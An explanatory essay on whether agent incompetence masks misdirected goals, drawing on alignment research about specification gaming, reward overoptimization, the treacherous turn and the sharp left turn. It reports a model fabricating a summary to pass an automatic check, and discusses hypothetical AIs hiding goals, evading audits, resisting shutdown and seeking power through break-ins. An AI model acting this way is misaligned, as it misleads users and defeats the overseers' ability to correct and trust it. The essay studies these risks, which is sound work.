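# Agent incompetence as a mask for misdirected goals

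## What the argument claims

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps, such as running code or using websites. Some agents pursue goals that their developers and users never intended, but such an agent may do no damage because it is too incompetent to succeed. The masking argument is that incompetence hides these misdirected goals, and that a more competent agent with the same goals would succeed in causing harm. This matters because AI companies judge each new agent partly by its predecessors' records. If the earlier agents were harmless only because they failed, their records are a weak reason to trust a more skilful successor.

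*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes an experiment on cheating in which models were given a command line and a set of small tasks, each described in a separate text file. One file, which should have held an article to summarize, was empty. The researchers told the models that an automatic check would verify only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. An honest agent would leave the gap or report it. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the check's code and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

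Suppose two agents both aim to get a complete-looking set of answers about those files past the check. The less capable agent makes mistakes at the command line and saves nothing the check will accept, so its user sees the failure and redoes the work. The more capable agent submits the invented summary among the real ones, and its user accepts it as true. Both agents have the same wrong goal, and the outcomes differ only because one agent is more skilled.

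The clumsy agent is hypothetical, but it has some basis in the experiment. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models without reasoning training (reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and coding) had more trouble making progress on this task, which made cheating impossible. It is unknown whether those models would have cheated if they had got further.

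### Wrong goals and honest mistakes

A misdirected goal, or wrong goal for short, is an objective that steers an agent's actions and differs from what its developers and users intend. It doesn't have to be sinister or long-lasting. For example, it could be getting a file past a check. Competence is how reliably an agent achieves its goals, whether or not it should have them.

The argument separates goals from competence, following the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI system is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano meant this to describe the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples because they think the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Teaching the assistant more about the operator's tastes would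 improve the shopping without making the assistant more aligned. Christiano called this kind of alignment "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

An agent can let people down by not trying to do what they want, or by trying and failing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws a similar distinction based on what the system knows. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake as the system causing harm without realizing it. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. The paper lists better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes. If an agent has the wrong goal, however, better capabilities can make matters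 worse by removing the blunders that kept it from achieving that goal.

The distinction can be hard to apply because the same command can fall on either side of it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is told to fix a storage overflow and deletes the production database. According to the paper, the agent has the right objective but has chosen a disastrous action if it is still trying to free up space, and it has a wrong objective if it has dropped the storage problem and taken up destroying data. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) applies a similar test to agents that operate computers. A reviewer reads the agent's written reasoning to judge whether the harm was part of its plan. The test is meant to isolate failures that better capabilities alone will not fix.

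Christiano also conceded that it may be meaningless to ask whether a very weak assistant is aligned, for example if it cannot recognize its operator or communicate with them. This complicates the masking argument, which concerns agents towards the low end of ability, because a very weak agent may have no settled goal for its incompetence to hide.

### Four premises

The argument needs four premises, and researchers can test each of them separately:

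1. Some agents have misdirected goals.
2. Lack of skill stops those agents from doing the harm.
3. The failed attempts are visible.
4. Added competence raises the completion rate faster than training lowers the attempt rate.

The attempt rate is the share of runs in which an agent starts to pursue the wrong goal, whether or not it succeeds. The completion rate is the share of attempts in which it achieves that goal.

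Modest wrong goals are common. Every frontier model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited flaws in its instructions at least some of the time in most of their eight settings. There is less evidence of more ambitious wrong goals. Anthropic (2026), in its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, reported a few dozen significant incidents from internal use of the model, nearly all involving early versions. The company was fairly confident that the worrying behaviour came from attempts to finish a user's task by unwanted means, rather than from an unrelated hidden goal. The masking argument can hold even if models have only modest wrong goals, provided that pursuing them competently does enough damage.

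Several experiments show that inability can look like good behaviour. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes a "Complexity Paradox" in which agents look safer on more complex tasks because the tasks exceed their planning ability, and the resulting failure looks like a refusal. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the hazard appears only on the pages they visit. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, set to high reasoning effort, took the harmful action in 0.2% of runs but hit the step limit in 93%, so the low figure reflects unfinished work and is little evidence of restraint. Developers also use inability in formal safety arguments. Shah and colleagues describe a type of safety case, for the misuse of AI by people, that relies on the system lacking the capability to cause harm and therefore stops holding once the system gains that capability.

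Incompetent agents can still do damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how many of 20 tasks led each of nine models to do damage. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, did damage on seven tasks, while the most capable models did so on one each. The models also differ in family and training, so this correlation doesn't prove that skill made the difference, but it is evidence against any general rule that incompetence prevents harm. One way to reconcile it with the masking argument is to treat blunders and wrong goals as separate sources of harm, where greater skill reduces the harm from blunders but may increase the harm from wrong goals.

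Developers who cite a model's track record assume that a wrong goal would have been visible. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasoned that its earlier models could not reliably hide a coherent wrong goal across heavy use. Such a goal would have produced warning signs, and the company had seen none. It gave this reasoning less weight than before because the jump in capability from the previous model was unusually large. The assumption fails if an agent behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed, a scenario called the "treacherous turn". It can also fail if an attempt collapses so early that it looks like a refusal, as in the Complexity Paradox. The developer may then count the result in the agent's favour even though the agent's goal was wrong.

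The premise about relative speed requires separate measurements of capability and propensity, which a single harm rate combines. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which places language models in simulated criminal scenarios, warns against choosing a model as safer merely because it scores lower on dangerous tasks. The model's propensity remains, and further training or better supporting software can bring it out. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by building tasks in which cheating takes little skill, so that weak and strong models would both reveal their propensity. The data-entry task shows that they did not fully succeed. They also acknowledged that easy tests may miss the more complex cheating that frontier models are capable of.

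### Expected loss per task

A short formula shows how the premises interact. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Anthropic's risk update splits up the probability: a model must attempt the harmful action, and the action must succeed. The company assesses the two separately. Dividing success into the agent's skill and the strength of the safeguards, and then adding severity, gives:

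**expected loss per task = attempt rate × completion rate × chance of not being stopped × size of loss**

The completion rate here is how often the agent would succeed without safeguards. The chance of not being stopped is the share of otherwise successful attempts that get past monitoring, access limits and human review. The size of loss is the average loss from one successful attempt.

The figures below are invented. The chance of not being stopped is set to 1, as if there were no safeguards.

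| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Completion rate | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of not being stopped | 1 | 1 |
| Size of loss | 1 unit | 10 units |
| **Expected loss per task** | **0.001** | **0.018** |
| Successful attempts per 10,000 tasks | 10 | 18 |
| Failed attempts per 10,000 tasks | 190 | 2 |

Attempts fell tenfold, but expected loss rose eighteenfold. A test that counted attempts would show a large improvement, and the count would be accurate. Failed attempts, which might have alerted the developer before any harm occurred, fell from 190 to 2 in every 10,000 tasks. The developer now has fewer attempts to notice and would discover most of them only through the damage they cause.

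Anthropic similarly described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Its system card compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up harder climbs in more dangerous places. The formula leaves out part of this effect because it counts only loss per task. People give a more capable agent more tasks and watch it less closely, so total loss can grow even when loss per task does not.

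In the invented example, the newer agent makes a tenth as many attempts, but each success causes ten times the loss. These two changes cancel out, so the eighteenfold increase in expected loss comes entirely from the higher completion rate. If each of the newer agent's successes caused a loss of 1 unit, as with the older agent, its expected loss would be 0.0018, still 1.8 times the older agent's. At those equal stakes, the newer agent would be safer if it completed fewer than half of its attempts.

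With the loss back at 10 units, reversing the result takes a much larger change. The attempt rate would have to fall below about 0.011%, or one task in 9,000. Alternatively, safeguards would have to stop more than 17 out of every 18 attempts that would otherwise succeed, again assuming that the older agent faced no safeguards. Either is possible, and a developer could pursue both at once.

This example assumes that failed attempts do no damage, which favours the masking argument. The results for small models in *No Task Fails Every Time* suggest that every failure might do some. Because the older agent fails so often, its expected loss would exceed the newer one's once each failure did a little over 0.9 units of damage. That is nearly as much as one of its successes does, so failures would have to be very destructive to reverse the comparison.

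An agent cannot complete more than 100% of its attempts, so one that starts at 5% can become at most twenty times as reliable, while one that starts at 90% can barely improve. If the 90% agent's successor makes a tenth as many attempts, with the same stakes and safeguards, expected loss falls by about nine-tenths. Masking is therefore strongest where the older agent nearly always failed, and it weakens as agents approach full reliability, although there is no similar limit on the size of a loss.

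### The related claim about generalization

People often make the masking argument alongside Nate Soares's claim, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Soares claims that when an AI system begins to perform well in situations far outside its training, its skills carry over to those situations, but the properties that kept its behaviour in line with its developers' intentions do not.

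The masking argument can hold even if Soares is wrong. Soares describes a system whose good behaviour breaks down as its abilities extend to new situations, but masking requires only a wrong goal that stays the same. If the clumsy agent in the data-entry example returned to the same files with the same objective but could now use the command line, the false summary would go through. Evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations would therefore count against Soares's claim, but it would not rule out that an agent's goal was wrong from the start.

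## Why added competence could make the same wrong goal harmful

A more competent agent succeeds more often, which raises the expected loss from a wrong goal if nothing else changes. Theorists have also described agents whose wrong goals do no harm, or even do some good, until the agents become more skilled. Some of these agents behave well only because they are mistaken about something. Others pursue a rough substitute for the right goal, which serves people well until the agent pursues it too hard. Still others become able to hide their goals. These accounts rest on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

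### Good behaviour that depends on a mistake

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers AI systems that search for plans that score well on an objective stored inside the system. Training selects such a system for its outputs, not its objective, so the system can do well in training even if its objective differs from its developers'.

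The paper calls a system *suboptimality aligned* if it has the wrong objective but behaves well in training because of a flaw in how it pursues that objective. The flaw might be a false belief, bad reasoning, missing information or too little computing power. One example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. It keeps the room clean because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. If it learns after training that this is false, it will stop cleaning. A capable machine with that objective could also do much more harm by destroying things.

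The robot's case is more deceptive than the data-entry example because the clumsy data-entry agent failed in a way its user could see, while the robot succeeds at the job its owners gave it. The robot pursues its wrong goal every time it cleans, so in one sense its attempt rate is 100%, but an observer would count no attempts.

Training makes it less unlikely that the robot's false belief would exactly cancel out its strange objective. Most mistakes about dirt would not produce a clean room, but training discards systems whose mistakes lead to bad scores and keeps those whose mistakes lead to good ones. Hubinger and colleagues give a second, perhaps more realistic, example that needs no false belief. Suppose a system can achieve the wrong objective in a simple way or a complicated way, and only the simple way is also good for people. The system behaves well until it has run long enough to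 discover the complicated way.

Both examples assume that the system contains an objective and a search process. Plenty of things produce useful results without either, such as a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. The paper acknowledges that the conditions under which training produces systems that search are very poorly understood, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. If an agent's behaviour comes from a collection of learned habits, there may be no fixed goal behind its mistakes, and correcting them may simply make it better at its job.

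A more serious difficulty is that training can change goals as well as skills. If the robot discovered the truth about dirt during training, it would stop cleaning and its score would fall. Further training would then push it back towards cleaning, perhaps by replacing its objective with a better one. The scenario is therefore most plausible when the agent becomes more competent after training, for example through new information, better tools or more time to think, all of which developers may add without retraining its goals.

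Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current large language models are "pretty well aligned", but that future ones remain a serious worry. Suboptimality alignment is one way both judgements could be right.

### Proxies that fail under strong optimization

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as a test score or a rating. An agent that pursues a proxy has a wrong goal by the definition used here, even if its developers chose the proxy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the proxy leaves out some things people care about.

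Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. These compete for users' limited attention and for screen space, which the model represents by capping the sum of their squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement.

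Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement but a diverse, contented community, and then steadily shifts resources towards the proxy. The starting values below are invented, but the rules come from the example.

| | Start | Early | Later | Proxy at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Engagement | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Diversity | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Well-being | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
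| **Proxy score** | **2** | **10** | **14** | **14.1** |
| **True utility** | **16** | **20** | **16** | **14.1** |

Optimizing the proxy first raises true utility from 16 to 20, the highest value possible, and then lowers it while the proxy score keeps improving. The final step raises the proxy score by about 1% and cuts true utility by about 12%. A weak optimizer that never got past the "early" column would look like a success, and designers who tracked only the proxy would have no reason to stop a stronger one at that point.

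In this example the damage ends when diversity and well-being reach zero, because pushing them below zero would use up resources again. The paper's main theorem covers worlds in which the damage has no such floor. It shows that, for any level of utility one cares to name, an agent that optimizes a fixed proxy as far as possible will eventually bring utility down to that level or lower, under these conditions:

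- The proxy rewards increases in some of the attributes that people value but omits at least one of them.
- The attributes compete for resources, so lowering one always makes room to raise another.
- Changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states above any given utility level is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
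- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts with the feasible states whose utility is at or above a chosen level. From the state in this set with the highest proxy score, an agent can lower an attribute that the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise one that it includes. The proxy score rises because the proxy doesn't measure the loss. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside the set, and an agent that keeps approaching the maximum must eventually leave the set, whatever optimization method it uses.

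The compactness condition rules out the case where people would always accept one unit less well-being for one more unit of revenue and the world allowed this exchange without limit. In that case, an agent could increase revenue forever without leaving people worse off. The theorem applies when these exchanges become worse as they go on, either because people value each extra unit of revenue less or because each unit requires giving up more well-being.

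The theorem concerns the limit of optimization, so it doesn't establish where the turning point lies or whether any particular agent has passed it. A newer agent might be twice as capable as its predecessor and still be at a point where more optimization helps. Applying the theorem to the masking argument also requires assuming that added competence makes an agent optimize further.

People also usually revise an objective after setting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell raise this objection themselves and work out two remedies. In the first, the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, so its gains on the proxy are real gains. They concede, though, that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. In the second, people regularly update the proxy or switch the agent off. In the recommendation example, they should first reward revenue and engagement,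 where a small share of the resources brings the most improvement, and stop once all four attributes reach 5.

Regular updates are guaranteed to help only if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and leaves them free to intervene. If the agent may waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. A more competent agent might waste less, but it might also work too fast for people to keep up. Unless developers limit how quickly agents can act, updates are therefore least dependable for the agents that most need correcting.

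### The overoptimization curve

In an early experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these models' scores to train or steer other models. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimized answers against these imperfect copies.

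The simplest method they tested is called best-of-n. A language model writes n answers to a question, and the proxy reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n applies more pressure to the proxy. The researchers found that the true reward, which here means the gold reward, followed this curve:

**true reward = d(α − βd)**

Here α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces it. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the optimized system. This divergence measures how many times more likely the optimized system is to give its answers than the original system is, averaged over those answers on a logarithmic scale. It is zero if optimization has changed nothing.

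Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.1. At d = 2 the true reward is 2 × (1 − 0.2), or 1.6. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero, the original model's average, at d = 10. Beyond that, the optimized answers are worse on average than the original model's. Halving β to 0.05 would double both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Larger reward models had a lower β, so on this curve a better proxy postpones the decline but does not prevent it.

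These constants only illustrate the shape. Selecting the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2, but reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers. The largest test used 60,000 answers, giving d of about 3.2. The researchers chose the formula using at most 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the result of the larger test.

The curve is good evidence that optimizing a proxy can backfire, but weaker evidence about competence, because the distance d measures how far selection or training has moved a model, not how skilled the model is. Gao and colleagues compared a language model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with one that had 6 billion. The larger model gave better answers from the start, but its greater skill did not make it exploit the proxy more: its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and true scores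 was almost the same.

That comparison covered only two sizes of model, both weak by current standards. The researchers thought their curves might break down for models that could actively manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not. They also noted that earlier work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had found abrupt changes in some environments. The result is a real objection to treating the curve as a law of competence, but it may not extend to stronger agents.

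*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fit these methods well. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer. Weaker models can therefore follow a crude proxy too far more readily than stronger ones, the opposite of what masking would suggest.

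Accurate general laws are still some way off. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal, and it analyses the amount of data and the distance from the original model separately. It points out that much earlier work took the proxy as given, without examining how much optimization its training data could support. Developers who don't know where the true reward peaks can still stop optimizing early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers on limiting optimization power to reduce the risk from badly specified objectives. Developers can also train a new reward model at regular intervals, which Gao and colleagues calculated should raise the true reward if the constants stay the same between rounds.

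### Concealment and the treacherous turn

An accurate safety record can still mislead. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which driverless trucks sometimes crash and military drones sometimes fire on civilians. Investigators blame the AI systems' poor judgement. Engineers build smarter systems, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment. Its behaviour keeps improving as they make it more intelligent, so they release it, with disastrous results.

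Bostrom concludes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The people in the story correctly measured a decline in accidents, but those accidents came from mistakes. Their data contain little information about what a system with a wrong goal would do once it became capable enough to achieve that goal.

This reversal is called the treacherous turn, and it can happen in several ways. In the best-known version, a weak AI realizes that people would stop it if it acted on its real goal, so it cooperates until they can no longer stop it. In a stranger version, the AI malfunctions in a reassuring way and lets its developers shut it down. The developers believe they have learned from the failure and put more trust in the next system, which has a similar goal.

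Another version involves no deception at first. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives good advice, earns money and is pleasant company, and it does all of this better as it becomes more capable. Eventually it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. This resembles Hubinger and colleagues' case of the simple and the complicated strategy. The AI's earlier good behaviour was sincere, so a test for deception would have found nothing.

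Strategic concealment requires more of an agent than the other accounts do. The agent's goal must extend beyond the current task, and the agent must understand that people would interfere if they knew about that goal. It must also expect to do better by waiting, and behave consistently enough to avoid detection. An agent that only wants to get a file past a check has little reason to wait.

Many people expect capable agents to meet these conditions because of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as power or protection from being changed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI agents will disempower humanity. This weakens the case for expecting concealment from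 capable agents in general, but doesn't rule it out in particular agents whose training has given them a long-term goal, and the masking argument needs only some agents of that kind.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a different objection in a 2015 essay also called *Superintelligence*. He expects a "sordid stumble" instead of a treacherous turn. He argues that deceiving people is difficult, so an AI's early attempts would probably be poor. An AI that lacked the values people want would therefore reveal this before it could deceive people well enough to hide it, and its developers would have a chance to respond.

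The disagreement is partly about timing. Developers will probably catch an AI that spends a long time both inclined to deceive and bad at it, but they may miss one that moves through that stage quickly or whose first attempts are subtle. Goertzel's reply also assumes that the inclination comes before the skill. An agent could become good at predicting what reviewers will accept by doing ordinary, honest work, and only later have a reason to mislead them, in which case its first attempt at deception would be competent.

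Catching an early deceiver helps only if its developers fix the goal. If they merely train it not to repeat the behaviour they noticed, the next version may have the same goal and show fewer signs of it. The stumble also doesn't protect against an AI that sincerely pleases its sponsor, because that AI has nothing to hide until it thinks of the electrodes. Goertzel's reply is strong against the idea that every AI with a wrong goal will successfully hide it from the start, but it doesn't rule out these slower ways for a wrong goal to become harmful.

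### Clumsy failures can be harmful or invisible

In the masking argument, failures do little damage and people can see them. Bostrom's truck crash is visible but not harmless. He attributes such crashes to poor judgement, which an agent with a wrong goal can also have. For example, an agent trying to cheat on a test might accidentally delete the user's files while looking for the answers. Deployed agents have already made destructive mistakes. Greater skill could prevent the accident but let the cheating succeed, so whether the user is better off depends on which would have done more harm.

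Other wrong goals never produce a visible failure while the agent is weak. The cleaning robot cleans, the recommendation system starts by improving its users' experience, and the sponsor is pleased with the advice. These systems are more dangerous than the masking argument implies, because they give no early warning. Evidence for the argument is also harder to find in their records, because nobody can count failed attempts that look like good work.

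Even a visible failure may not reveal the goal behind it. A user who receives half-finished files will probably conclude that the agent wasn't capable enough and switch to a more capable one. That is the right decision if the first agent was honestly trying to finish. But if it was trying to get invented answers past the check, and its replacement has the same goal, the user has removed the only obstacle to the deception, which was the first agent's incompetence.

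### Dangerous steps in hopeless plans

Competence can also be uneven. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 24 November 2026) argues that an agent could carry out the dangerous parts of a plan that has no plausible chance of succeeding. AI models are often very good at narrow tasks whose results a computer can check, such as hacking, but they may be much worse at judging whether a successful hack would advance a larger plan.

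This departs from a common assumption about AI takeover. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI trying to take over is making a rational choice, with at least some realistic chance of success and a decent sense of what that chance is. An agent that couldn't win therefore wouldn't try, though Carlsmith allows that one could relax these assumptions. Taylor argues instead that training can give models a tendency to seek power for its own sake, which could come from reinforcement learning or from the persona a model adopts. A model with this tendency might try to take over regardless of its chances.

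Suppose an agent plans to break into a company's servers, copy itself elsewhere and then take control of a country. The break-in succeeds in 90% of attempts, each time leaving a company with compromised servers, but the agent never achieves the last step. A calculation that counted only completed plans would therefore put the expected loss at zero. Estimating the harm would require applying the loss formula to each dangerous step separately.

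The example also shows that treating competence as a single quantity can be misleading. Better hacking skills would make this agent more dangerous, while better judgement might lead it to abandon the plan. Taylor therefore expects a period of vulnerability before AI systems are capable of a rational takeover attempt, and recommends paying more attention to controlling which options a model has. For instance, a developer could restrict the agent's access to outside networks without first working out whether its larger plan makes sense.

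The argument depends on models having these tendencies strongly enough to act on them. Taylor illustrates the possibility with three hypothetical scenarios. If such an attack happened, it would probably fail in a way that exposed the agent's goal. Goertzel would then be right that the first agents to try would stumble, but the break-in would already have caused damage.

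## Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

Soares claims that capabilities generalize further than alignment, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because "further" has at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of "further"

The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment can mean that an agent's skills keep working in more kinds of situation than its good behaviour does. It can also mean that skills improve faster than behaviour from one generation of agents to the next, or that a large gain in skill undoes good behaviour that an agent already had.

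Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent trained on office software keeps confidential files private in 99% of office tasks. It then starts work in a hospital, where it completes 90% of its tasks but respects patients' privacy in only 60%, so its skills have generalized further than its good behaviour. If its successor completes 98% of hospital tasks and respects privacy in 62%, skills have also improved faster than good behaviour. Breakage would mean that good behaviour failed where it used to hold. For instance, the successor might work out how to evade the office's audits, and its privacy record there would fall from 99% to 70%.

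The masking argument requires only that the completion rate rise faster than the attempt rate falls, which is a limited version of the speed claim. Skills don't have to generalize further than good behaviour, because the better agent may be doing the same tasks as the old one. Good behaviour doesn't have to break down either, although a breakdown would add to the danger by giving wrong goals to agents that previously had none.

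### Soares's argument

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI system that generalizes well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects its most impressive feats to be ones its developers didn't train it on, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls the transition to this level of generality the "sharp left turn". It requires only intelligence general enough to be dangerous, of the kind that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and the AI doesn't have to rewrite itself.

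The argument begins with the claim that skills would generalize because very different training tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking. Soares compares this to arithmetic, where the same simple laws apply whenever people pool their apples and share them out. A system can therefore arrive at general skills from many starting points, like a ball that rolls into the same basin from any side. Soares calls this basin an "attractor well".

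Those lessons about thinking don't determine an agent's goals. Good planning helps an agent whether it aims to cure a disease or spread one. Soares calls the objective a free parameter, meaning that it can vary while the skills stay the same. Training may push the objective in roughly the right direction, but Soares sees no basin that would draw it the rest of the way towards what people want.

Competence also gives an agent reasons to get around its restraints. An agent can't finish its task if people switch it off, so staying on is useful for almost any objective. An agent that accepts shutdown only out of trained habit may drop the habit once it understands this.

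Soares illustrates the argument with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. It trains one system to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. It discourages strip-mining in *Minecraft*, as practice for leaving the world undisturbed, and teaches the system to answer moral dilemmas correctly. It also corrects a reasoning error, training the system not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. The training works until the sharp left turn. The correction to the system's reasoning then carries over to new situations because accurate beliefs serve any objective, but the training to accept shutdown fails because shutdown would interfere with the system's objective.

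The shared lessons and the free parameter support the claim about reach. They also give some support to the claim about speed, since almost any extra training will improve general skills but only well-aimed training will improve the objective. The claim about breakage depends on the last step, the incentive to get around restraints. *Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's post, points out that many readers miss these dynamics and think the post observes only that skills have generalized better so far. The last step is also the most demanding, because the system needs an objective that gives it something to gain by resisting. Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence apply directly to this step but don't affect the argument about reach.

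Even if Soares is right about the mechanism, disaster doesn't follow automatically. The sharp left turn combines several claims that could be true or false separately:

- Capabilities generalize to many fields, including ones for which nobody trained the system.
- Alignment methods that worked on earlier systems fail during this transition.
- People cannot prevent the transition or align the system in time, either because they don't notice it or because they make too little progress once they do.

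The risk would be greater if skills in different fields improved together, and if they improved suddenly, but the threat doesn't depend on either. Skills could improve suddenly if one missing skill had been holding back many others. For example, a system might learn how its own training and deployment work, and could then use that knowledge in all its plans. A gradual transition could still be dangerous if alignment methods stopped working and people responded too slowly. Evidence of steady progress is therefore only partial evidence against the threat.

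### Feedback on skills and feedback on goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a related argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AI system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects whatever produced them. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". Training may not correct a wrong objective, because the objective can produce good behaviour in every case that training covers and bad behaviour elsewhere.

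Yudkowsky also thinks that general intelligence has a relatively simple core but alignment does not. He thinks accepting correction is especially unnatural for a system that plans. He compares this to taking a machine that has learned arithmetic from many problems and training it to accept, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The machine might give that answer on the training problems, but the answer would conflict with the rest of the arithmetic it has learned, and new problems would probably expose the conflict.

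One reply is that developers can correct a model's goals as well as its skills. They train models on people's judgements of their answers, and these corrections reach the model in the same way as corrections to its predictions. Developers can do this, but people's judgements are the less accurate kind of feedback. Yudkowsky notes that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly has learned the errors as well. The model could also get a high rating by fooling the rater, whereas fooling people can't stop a badly designed bridge from failing in a storm.

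*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the AI company Goodfire, makes two arguments about this difference. The first concerns careless training. If developers want a model to memorize weather data and accidentally give it Spanish Wikipedia, it will be worse at weather than they hoped but will still know more than before. Many flawed training setups improve general skills in this way, but a flawed setup for teaching values may just teach the wrong values. The second argument is that a model with exactly the intended values might score worse than one without them, for instance because it stops to ask whether an endless series of maths problems is a good use of its time. Training would then favour a different objective even in familiar situations.

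The other difference appears after training. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that answers involving logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When it uses a logarithm to design a suspension bridge, the design fails, and the model can trace the error and stop relying on the rule. Now suppose training has taught a model to value both seeming nice and making people dependent on it. The model might notice the second desire, but no comparable failure would show that the desire is a mistake, so whether the model tries to remove it depends on what the model already values.

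This is good support for masking, because it explains how an agent could repair its skills while keeping its wrong goal. It is weaker support for breakage, because a model that judges its desires by its present values has a reason to keep those values if they are good. The essay allows that a model might merge or reinterpret its desires in unpredictable ways, which could damage good values as well as bad ones, but the logarithm example gives no reason to think this is likely.

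### The analogy with evolution

Soares and Yudkowsky both rely on one historical case, human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on their genes, including copies carried by relatives. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which led them to survive and have children in the conditions of the time. They couldn't have reasoned about genetic fitness. Humans now can, but they haven't made it their goal, and they invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children.

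On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gives a similar example about food. A taste for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily until technology produced foods like Oreos. In both cases, new options turned a small difference between what people wanted and what selection favoured into a large one. Yudkowsky adds that farming did not cause the break with reproduction. The break came much later, with contraception, during a burst of invention, so the long record of apparent alignment before it gave no warning.

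Humans don't pursue genetic fitness as such, even though many want children. *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that very few people try to maximize their number of descendants. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, and most tyrants never used their power to have thousands of children. It is harder to say whether evolution failed, because it has no intentions to judge the result against. Humanity has not died out, and if it spread to other planets, its genes would do very well.

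A more damaging objection concerns how humans became so capable. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one small change to the species. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes.

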